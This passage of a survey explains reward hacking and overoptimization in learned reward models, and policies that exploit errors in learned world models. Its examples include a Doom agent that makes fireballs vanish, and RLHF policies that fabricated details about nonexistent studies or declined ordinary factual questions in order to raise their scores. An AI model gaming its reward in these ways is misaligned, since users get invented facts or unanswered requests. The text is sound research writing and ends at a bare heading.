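In an earlier paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy reward, meaning any stand-in for the true reward, could be good enough that optimizing it never does harm. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

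In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

This changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic and the kitchen, and another cleans the attic and, half the time, the bedroom. The first has the higher true reward, 2 against 1.5, but the two-room proxy ranks it lower, 1 against 1.5. More generally, the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues states that when policies can randomize freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards values every policy equally. Considering only policies that are close to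 the best under the proxy does not remove this restriction. But with a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

A learned reward model is therefore almost certainly hackable as Skalse and colleagues define it, but they concede that their definition may be too strict because it counts policies that optimization would hardly ever find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, even if doing so would earn a high true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to ordinary use, in which reward hacking occurs when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Under this definition, a policy whose true reward rises and then falls by half of that gain has not hacked the reward.

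### Heavy and light tails

The harm from optimization also depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as the true value plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of the error exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential function as the threshold rises.

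Suppose that, for answers from the reference policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.15 nats. Giving answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 answers also raises the average by at least 10, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. So a policy can have an enormous average score while being almost indistinguishable from the reference policy and no more useful.

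This trick requires a much larger KL divergence when errors have light tails. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the same gain would require about 10 nats, and normally distributed errors would require far more. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the policy's true value grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty.

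An example in the same paper shows how much the independence assumption matters. True values have a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exact for answers worth less than −1 or more than 1, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers in between. Its errors average zero at every level of true value, and their tails are light. Yet nearly all the very highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so the true value of the selected answer tends to zero as selection gets stronger.

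Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens under best-of-n sampling when the true reward has an upper limit.

| Errors in the reward model | True reward of the selected answer as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of true reward | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Eventually returns to that of a random answer |
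| Normal, but largest for bad answers | Can end below that of a random answer |

Their simulations, with n up to 512, matched this pattern. In one failing case with unequal normal noise, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. With some heavy-tailed errors, the decline would begin only after 512 samples, so a curve that is still rising does not show that a larger n would be safe.

The effect of optimization also depends on which answers the reward model overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two reward models, each with a largest overestimate of 0.9, in a small example that it computes exactly. One model overrates rare, poor answers, and the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 as optimization gets stronger. With the other, which overrates an answer that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. *Inference-Time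 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists these two patterns along with steady improvement and an initial decline followed by recovery.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed on random text and on answers from a chatbot, although one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score too highly. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, and the text was so improbable that the KL divergence would be 13 nats. This suggests light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. The researchers doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

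### Measurements with a substitute for human judgment

Collecting enough human judgments to measure these effects is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' outputs.

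The true reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in true reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and β is unrelated to the penalty strength above. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

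In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models allowed the true reward to rise further before it declined. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In the reinforcement learning runs, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, since independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model would not make the true reward fall.

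The design did not account for any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want, and it kept the reward model fixed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. Overoptimization decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The gain in true reward is at most

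σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm. In this model, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. For best-of-n, that means choosing among ten times as many answers.

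To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The predicted curve closely matched the highest true reward that best-of-n reached. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fit about as well, but under both curves each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data.

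### Measurements on real tasks and in recent training

Mathematics and programming allow more direct tests, because a program can check the answers. Gui and colleagues studied 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. In the worst of these, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs yielded a correct program 17 percentage points less often than picking at random. A Starling 7B reward model did almost as badly, which supports the warning that light-tailed scores do not guarantee good selections.

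The other 59 combinations did not have this problem. Simple accuracy at ranking answers was also about as good as a measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting n would help. So average accuracy can be a useful guide in practice, despite the worst-case theorems.

Other recent tests of best-of-n found the same gap between scores and true reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models for choosing among up to 405 answers. The standard Bradley–Terry model gave its choices the highest scores of the three, but the gold model rated them lowest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that sampling more candidate actions in robot control also increasingly favours those with overoptimistic scores.

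A reward model's accuracy is a weaker guide to the results of reinforcement learning, which can move the policy much further than best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces an accuracy test for reward models, finds that scores on the test are informative about best-of-n performance. It also finds that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

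In an October 2026 experiment that shows how this can happen, Wang, Du and colleagues (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against a reward model from each family. The two reward models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons (79.8%). Two larger reward models together supplied the true reward, and training ran for 600 steps with a KL penalty.

The true reward rose and then levelled off, while the scores kept climbing. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the increase in score had no matching increase in true reward. The true reward fell from its peak by at most 0.10 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for keeping this drop small, and the drop was larger in a trial run with a weaker penalty. That fits the earlier results, since Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. In separate tests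 with best-of-64, increasing the reward models' training data from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000 reduced the share of the gain that was not real from 42% to 17%.

The two reward models were equally accurate and neither could check facts, but their errors differed. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident detail. Policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% and 95% before this training. The Llama model gave higher scores to signs of diligence. Policies trained against it fabricated much less, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer.

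## Learned dynamics models: policies that exploit the model's errors

Each action a robot or game-playing agent takes changes the situation in which it must choose the next one. To compare plans, the agent needs to predict how the world will respond. A dynamics model, also called a world model, is a learned model that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in a dynamics model by using the model's errors, but does worse in reality.

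### Planning inside a learned model

Learning to act with the help of a dynamics model is called model-based reinforcement learning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, describe the basic procedure:

1. Run some initial policy in the real world and record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state.
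2. Fit a dynamics model to these transitions, for example by minimizing the squared difference between the predicted and actual next states.
3. Use the model to find a plan with a high predicted total reward, or to train a policy.
4. Act on the result in the real world.

In the third step, a planner gives the model the current state and a candidate action, receives a predicted next state, feeds that back in with the next action, and adds up the predicted rewards. Another option is to train a policy on experience the model generates. Dyna-Q, an algorithm from 1991, updates its estimates after each real step and then again on several simulated ones. Both approaches reduce the need for real experience, which is slow and expensive to collect with a physical robot.

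Gammelli and colleagues say that the procedure works for fairly well-behaved systems if the data cover enough states and actions. Otherwise, the search in the third step can select plans that lead to states the initial policy rarely visited, where the model is least accurate. With four possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are about 10³⁰ plans, so a model that badly overrates only one plan in a billion overrates about 10²¹ plans.

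### A policy that stopped the fireballs

Roboticists have known since the 1990s that controllers can exploit flaws in a simulator. The best-known early demonstration with a learned simulator is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

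Ha and Schmidhuber trained one neural network to compress each video frame of a game. They trained another, on recordings of random play, to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a policy with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this simulated game and tested it in the real one.

In early runs, the policy moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the policy could make it disappear by moving. These tricks worked only because the model sometimes broke the rules of the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), retelling the case, describes how the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network." The policy also received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber think made such tricks easier to find.

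To make the model's quirks harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. At a low temperature, the model almost always produces the most likely outcome.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
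| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the policy survived almost to the time limit inside the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averages 210. This is a less clear case of exploitation than the vanishing fireballs, because the policy did not have to find the model's error. The simulated monsters never fire at this temperature, whatever the player does, so almost any policy gets a near-perfect score and learns nothing from training.

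At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated fireballs moved less predictably than real ones, and the player sometimes died for no reason. Training under these harder conditions produced a policy that survived for 1,092 steps in the real game, compared with 820 for the best earlier result. Scores inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, while scores in the real game rose and then fell, so finding the best temperature required tests in the real game.

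The same kind of model caused no such harm when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy in the real environment, a car-racing game. They used the model only to give the policy information about what was likely to happen next, which raised the average score from 632 to 906. Because the real game determined the score, the policy could gain nothing from the model's errors.

### How one-step errors compound

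Predictions also get worse the further ahead they go, even when no policy is exploiting the model's errors. Most dynamics models learn to predict a single step. To plan 50 steps ahead, the agent has to feed the model's output back into it 49 times, so most predictions start from a state that is already slightly wrong and may resemble nothing in the training data.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a limit on the total error. If each step adds an error of at most Δ, and one step can multiply the distance between two states by at most K, then the error after n steps is at most

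Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

Whether a model's one-step accuracy is sufficient depends on how errors grow over later steps. Suppose a model predicts a robot's position to within 1 cm at each step, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most K. If K is 0.9, as it might be for a robot that tends to settle back into a resting position, the total error never exceeds 10 cm. After 50 steps, it can reach 50 cm if K is 1 and 11.6 metres if K is 1.1.

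For decisions, the important error is the one in a policy's value. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits this error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event one step ahead, over all states and actions. An agent that discounts each later step by γ has an effective horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, and h is also the most that any policy can be worth. In the form that *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives, the lemma states that the model misjudges the value of any policy by at most

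2γδh².

The limit grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in predicted rewards are much less severe: an error of 0.01 in every reward can change a policy's value by at most 1 at a horizon of 100. With δ = 0.01 and the same horizon, the lemma's limit is 198, which says nothing, because no policy is worth more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the smallest limit that holds in general. When the rewards are known, it is

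h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ),

or 49.75 in this case.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) gives an example in which an error this large occurs. The example can be pictured as a machine that gives a reward of 1 at each step until it breaks. On one setting it never breaks, and on the other it has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. A dynamics model that swaps the two settings gets each probability wrong by at most 0.01. But with a discount factor of 0.99, which is an effective horizon of 100 steps, the safe setting is worth 100 and the risky one 50.25. An agent that trusts the model chooses the risky setting, expecting 100, and loses about half of the available reward.

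Like the 2e bound for single choices, the lemma requires the model to be accurate for every action in every state. The survey also gives a version that uses the average error on the training data, but it adds a second term for how far the policy's behaviour departs from that of the policy that collected the data. Optimizing a policy inside the model can make this second term large, just as training against a reward model can change a chatbot's answers.

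### Models that reverse the ranking of policies

An agent that overestimates every policy by the same amount still chooses the best one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore look at how a dynamics model ranks policies. They call the model exploitable if some policy is better than another in reality but worse in the model. They adapted this definition from Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards.

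Their main theorem covers sets of policies that can vary continuously, for instance by making an action slightly more or less probable. On such a set, a dynamics model is exploitable unless the policies rank in exactly the same order in the model as in reality, or all the policies are equally good in reality or in the model.

In their proof, Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider small changes to a policy. If some small change raises the policy's value in reality and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two values always rise and fall together, and they prove that the two rankings are then identical. The theorem still applies if the set contains only policies close to the best.

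Nearly every learned model is exploitable in this sense, because almost none ranks all policies correctly. But a reversed pair does not imply that the agent chooses a bad policy. Suppose three policies have true values of 10, 5 and 4, and the model estimates their values as 10, 4 and 5. The model reverses the last two, but the agent still picks the best policy and has no regret. Even when a reversal leads the agent to pick a worse policy, the loss can be too small to matter, as when that policy's true value is within 0.01 of the best.

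A model can also be quite inaccurate and still rank policies well. In one of the paper's examples, the model blends the true probabilities with pure chance, so some of its probabilities are off by as much as 14 percentage points. It still correctly ranks policies that differ in how often they take one of two actions, because the blending doesn't change which action is better.

Skalse and colleagues found that for any finite set of policies, an imperfect but unhackable reward always exists. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that the proof needs one more condition, which rules out only unusual cases. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite and stops at the first point where two policies tie. The resulting reward no longer matches the true ranking, but it is still unhackable because no pair of policies has reversed order.

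This argument does not carry over to dynamics. Transition probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1, whereas rewards can be any numbers. A policy's value also changes in direct proportion to rewards but depends on probabilities in a more complicated way. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with three policies for which the guarantee fails. One policy earns a reward of 1 in every state, another earns nothing anywhere, and the third earns a reward in only one of two states. These policies have the same order under every possible dynamics model, so no model gives an imperfect ranking without reversing a pair.

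The example contains no exploitable model, so it shows only that a guarantee is missing for finite lists of policies. It does not support the paper's conclusion that exploitation persists on them. Finite lists are also easier to handle in practice, because a sufficiently accurate model will rank all the policies correctly if no two have exactly the same value. Which finite lists allow an imperfect but unexploitable model remains an open question.

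### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals hardly matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a graded version. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies that it and reality rank in opposite orders, both by a margin of more than ε. The safe horizon is the longest effective horizon at which a model with a largest error of δ is guaranteed not to be ε-exploitable:

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

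Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the tolerance ε is 1, the most an agent can earn in one step. The formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows a horizon of 101, so planning about ten times as far requires a model error a hundred times smaller. The machine example confirms the first figure. At a horizon of 11, the safe setting is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so an agent that chooses the risky setting by mistake loses exactly 1, which equals the tolerance.

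The requirement is less strict if the tolerance grows with the horizon. If an agent can accept reversals of up to a tenth of the highest possible value, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 12, and an error of 0.0001 allows one of about 1,100. A designer therefore has to decide whether losses matter in absolute terms or as a share of the highest possible value.

The formula describes the worst case, so beyond the safe horizon some models with an error of δ are ε-exploitable, but many are not. The more serious limitation is that δ is the model's largest error, while tests measure its average error. A model with an average error of 0.0001 can still be completely wrong about one action in one state. In that case δ is 1, and with a tolerance of 1 the safe horizon is only two steps.

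### Accurate models that are bad for control

Developers usually train dynamics models to predict one step ahead and judge them by their average accuracy. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more accurate models lead to better control. It measured accuracy by likelihood, the probability a model assigns to what happened (higher likelihood means lower log loss). Likelihood did not always correlate with how well the agent performed its task. The paper calls this objective mismatch, because developers optimize one quantity in the hope of improving another.

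Lambert and colleagues explain that a model can support a task without being accurate everywhere, and that a model that is accurate overall may be too inaccurate in the states that matter for the task. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) adds that the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour, because an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictive accuracy and the quality of actions are often uncorrelated.

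A model can look accurate because the agent never tries anything good, as an experiment in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) shows. The agents in the experiment learn to make a simulated dog run, and they predict both the next state and the long-run reward. An agent trained without planning made only small errors in its long-run reward predictions, but it ran poorly. Spieler and Behnke then used its predictions to rate the runs of a much better policy. The predictions were far too low and almost the same for every run, apparently because the agent had never encountered actions that earn high rewards. A test on the agent's own behaviour could not have revealed this error, since it concerned actions that the agent did not take.

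A model's accuracy in the states a policy visits does seem to correlate with good performance. For a stronger agent on the same task, runs with larger errors in long-run predictions earned less reward. The rank correlation was −0.74 when the agent used its policy alone and between −0.59 and −0.66 when it also planned ahead. This does not prove that the errors caused the low reward, because an unexpected fall would both reduce the reward and make the prediction wrong.

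Mismatch is less of a problem when an agent has a single task in a stable environment. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the model then needs to be accurate only in the situations that the agent's policy leads to, but that this narrow accuracy becomes a serious weakness if the environment changes. Mismatch also affects robots that train with simulated people. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) observes that developers mostly judge models of human behaviour by how closely they match recorded behaviour, rather than by how much they help a robot learn.

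### Predicting only what affects value

One response to the mismatch is to use a model's limited capacity mainly for what planning needs, as *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) proposes. Planning algorithms repeatedly compute Bellman updates. A Bellman update takes an estimate of each state's value and returns the reward for a policy's next action plus the discounted average value of the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of value estimates if they produce the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy with an estimate.

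Suppose a robot's next step is equally likely to lead to a red room or a blue room, and each room is worth 5. A model that always predicts the red room has a very low likelihood, but it still gives the correct average value, 5. By contrast, Ha and Schmidhuber's frame compressor was trained without any information about rewards. It reproduced the detailed brick patterns on the walls in Doom, which don't affect the score, but failed to reproduce the road tiles that determine the score in the racing game.

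Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle underlies the success of several well-known systems, including MuZero, which learned to play go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) says that models trained this way can outperform traditionally trained ones with the same limits on capacity.

Value equivalence holds only for the chosen policies and value estimates. If a new task makes the blue room worth 0, the next step is worth 2.5 on average, but the model still predicts 5. A policy outside the chosen set may also exploit the model's errors, so the set has to include every policy the search might reach. Value equivalence therefore makes the prediction problem smaller, but the model must still be accurate for the action chosen.

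Eysenbach and colleagues try to remove the mismatch by training the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the reward the policy will earn in reality. Improving either the model or the policy raises this bound. An algorithm loosely based on this idea performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks that require a lot of exploration.

### Why agents often succeed anyway

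Despite these problems, many agents now learn or plan successfully inside learned models. Besides MuZero, Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite the Dreamer agents, whose policies train entirely inside a dynamics model. One reason is that developers usually alternate between collecting new data with the improved policy and retraining the model. If a policy relies on an error, the real outcome differs from the prediction, and the next round of training can correct the error. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their Doom model only on data from random play, but they expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds.

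Many agents also plan only a short way ahead and replan constantly. In model predictive control, an agent carries out only the first action of each plan, observes the resulting state and plans again from there. This keeps one-step errors from compounding for long.

At each step of Spieler and Behnke's Dream-MPC, a learned policy proposes five short plans. Dream-MPC adjusts each plan to increase its predicted reward, minus a small penalty where the model's predictions are uncertain, and then carries out the first action of the best plan. With three-step plans, this takes 15 evaluations of the model, compared with 9,216 for the sampling method it replaces. Longer plans sometimes led to worse results, and Spieler and Behnke suggest that errors in the model may be the reason.

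Spieler and Behnke also checked directly for model exploitation. The agent, a version of Dream-MPC built on Dreamer, received only images and planned 15 steps ahead. Its task was to swing up an acrobot, a two-link pendulum whose motion is chaotic. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the difference between predicted and actual rewards was small. They think this is probably because the horizon is short enough, and that replanning may also compensate for the model's errors.

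This is good evidence of low disappointment, but only on one task. It does not show that regret was low, because an agent can predict its own results accurately and still miss much better ones. The Dreamer version averaged 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on this task, while another version of Dream-MPC, which also received only images, averaged 288.

A three-step plan also leaves out most of an action's consequences, so the agent adds a learned estimate of the final state's value. An optimizer can exploit errors in that estimate instead of errors in the dynamics model. Spieler and Behnke cite research showing that TD-MPC2, a leading agent of this type, overestimates these values. In their own tests with the running dog, it overestimated them early in training and underestimated them by the end.

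Even so, the overall results are strong. Spieler and Behnke compared several agents on eight simulated control tasks, each scored out of 1,000. Their best version of Dream-MPC averaged 725, compared with 657 for TD-MPC2 and 302 for SAC, a standard method with no dynamics model. Training inside a model was not enough by itself, since Dreamer-v3, which trains inside one but does not plan while acting, averaged 239.

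These agents could make mistakes in a simulator and learn from them. On real roads, collecting data on the model's errors may be dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. That may have been a simple modelling failure, with no optimizer exploiting the error, but it shows that people can be injured when such errors have to be learned from on the road. Developers who must rely on a fixed set of recordings usually make the agent avoid uncertain states or try to repair the model.

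Some of the newest dynamics models generate video and learn from internet-scale recordings. According to *RENEW*, even large models of this kind still produce scenes in which objects pass through solid surfaces, or appear and vanish between frames. People notice these errors easily, but a planner that only adds up predicted rewards would favor plans that rely on them if that raised the total. In the paper's maze example, a valid route takes seven steps, but a model that lets the agent pass through a wall predicts a three-step route.

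## Expected values that are too costly to compute

Even a model with no errors may be of little help with a decision if working out its implications takes more computation than anyone has. Suppose a text predictor gives the exact probability of every possible next word after any passage. Someone choosing between two drafts of a letter wants to know how likely each one is to bring a refusal in the first 100 words of the reply. Multiplying 100 next-word probabilities gives the probability of any particular 100-word opening. But the chance of a refusal is the sum of these probabilities over every opening that contains one. As with the chatbot answers discussed earlier, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible openings, far too many to go through.

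### How hard the sum can be

Some models allow a shortcut. If each word depended only on the one before it, we could calculate the probability of each possible second word, then each possible third word, and so on, reaching the 100th word after 100 rounds of arithmetic. This doesn't work for a good text predictor, because each word may depend on all the earlier ones.

The same problem arises in belief networks, which describe many uncertain variables by listing how the probabilities of each one depend on a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in belief networks is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method that worked for every network would also quickly solve a large class of difficult problems. One of these is satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true.

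Exact text predictors can have the same difficulty. Suppose a text always consists of 100 random binary digits, followed by "yes" if the digits satisfy a certain formula and "no" if they don't. Every next-word probability is easy to compute, because it is one half for each digit and then 0 or 1 for the last word. But the chance that the text ends in "yes" is the number of solutions divided by 2¹⁰⁰, so deciding whether it is above zero means solving the satisfiability problem. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that computing exact probabilities in belief networks is as hard as counting solutions, which most experts consider harder than deciding whether a solution exists.

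Approximation can be just as hard. A method that guarantees estimates within 10% of the true probability has to distinguish a probability of 0 from a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Guaranteeing an absolute error of at most, say, 0.01 is much easier until the decision maker has to account for an observation. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can therefore guarantee a fixed error bound smaller than the 0.5 achieved by always answering 0.5.

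These results assume that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The results for methods that use random numbers need the stronger assumption that NP ≠ RP, which roughly means that randomness does not make NP-hard problems easy. All of these results describe the worst case. Exact inference is fast when the links in a belief network form a tree, and Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that approximation is fast when no probability in the network is close to 0 or 1 and there are only a few observations. A particular predictor may therefore be much easier to use than the worst case, but no fast method will work for every predictor.

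### The cost of sampling rare events

People usually avoid the sum by sampling. The predictor generates many replies, picking each word with its correct probability, and the decision maker counts the refusals. However many replies are possible, 10,000 samples give an estimated chance of refusal with a standard error of at most half a percentage point, which is accurate enough to choose between letters.

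Estimating the probability of a rare event takes far more samples. If an event has a small probability p, an estimate from N samples has a relative standard error of about 1/√(pN). Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million samples, of which about 100 would contain the event. At one second per sample, that is about three years of computing for a single action. With only 10,000 samples, the event has a 99% chance of never appearing, in which case the decision maker can't tell a risk of one in a million from one in a trillion.

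This matters when the rare event dominates the expected utility. Suppose a plan has a utility of 1 unless a disaster occurs, and the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance and a utility of −10 million. The plan's expected utility is about −9. A decision maker who runs 10,000 simulations will see no disaster about 99 times in 100, and will estimate the plan's value at 1. In most of the remaining cases, they will see one disaster and estimate about −999. The estimates are unbiased, since they average about −9, but nearly all of them favour the plan over doing nothing. The predictor in the earlier flood example understated the risk, whereas this one is exactly right and the error comes from running too few simulations.

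### Maximizing over sampled averages

A sampled average is a noisy estimate even when the model is exact, so choosing the plan with the highest average is still subject to the optimizer's curse. A decision maker considering a single plan like the one above wrongly prefers it to doing nothing 99% of the time, and the chance that at least one plan looks better than doing nothing rises to 99.99% when there are two such plans.

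The problem gets worse when choices follow one another. Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* describes a 2007 paper, written with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu, about decision trees in which choices alternate with chance events. A tree made up only of chance events is fairly simple to evaluate because the average of an average is an average, and so is a tree made up only of choices, because the maximum of a maximum is a maximum. When the two alternate, no such simplification is possible, so the decision maker has to average the outcomes of each option at the last choice, take the higher average, then average those results to evaluate the choice before it, and so on back to the start.

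Suppose every choice has two options, and the decision maker draws 100 samples for each, so a single choice takes 200 samples. If each sample leads to another choice that needs 200 of its own, three choices in a row take 8 million samples and five take 320 billion.

The errors also add up over successive choices. If every option is worth zero and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 100 samples has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the higher of two such averages will be too high by a mean of 0.056. Each earlier choice adds about the same error, so the estimated value of a tree with ten choices in a row is nearly 0.6 too high. Gelman, Rogard and Lu considered evaluating a random sample of the tree and inferring the rest statistically. They showed that the most natural estimate is biased, and used simulations to study two alternatives, the parametric bootstrap and a hierarchical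 Bayesian model.

Sampling error shrinks with more computing, unlike the errors of a learned model. If a decision maker compares a million equally good actions using 100 samples for each, the winner's estimate is about 0.49 too high. With 10,000 samples for each, it is only 0.05 too high, but the comparison takes 10 billion samples. Simulating every action with the same random events, such as the same weather, takes less computing and also improves the comparison, because errors that all the actions share do not change their ranking.

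### Checking an answer and finding one

A decision maker who can compute the value of any single action may still be unable to find a good one. Suppose an electronic lock opens for only one key, a string of 128 binary digits, and the decision maker has a perfect model of the lock. They can use the model to check any key quickly and without error. But there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and if the lock is well designed, no method is much faster than trying them one by one. At a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years. Someone who gives up and enters a random key that fails has the highest possible regret but no disappointment, because the model correctly predicted the failure.

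Expected values can be hard to compute even when there are few options. Suppose a text contains 100 digits and ends in "yes" when they satisfy a formula. Someone who sees that the last word is "yes" must bet on whether the first digit is 1. There are only two options, but working out the odds can be as hard as solving the formula.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example in which it is easy to estimate the probability of an output but infeasible to find an input that produces it. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, turns any input into 256 binary digits. Its outputs look random, so a random input has about a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing any particular output.

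### Rare outputs of language models

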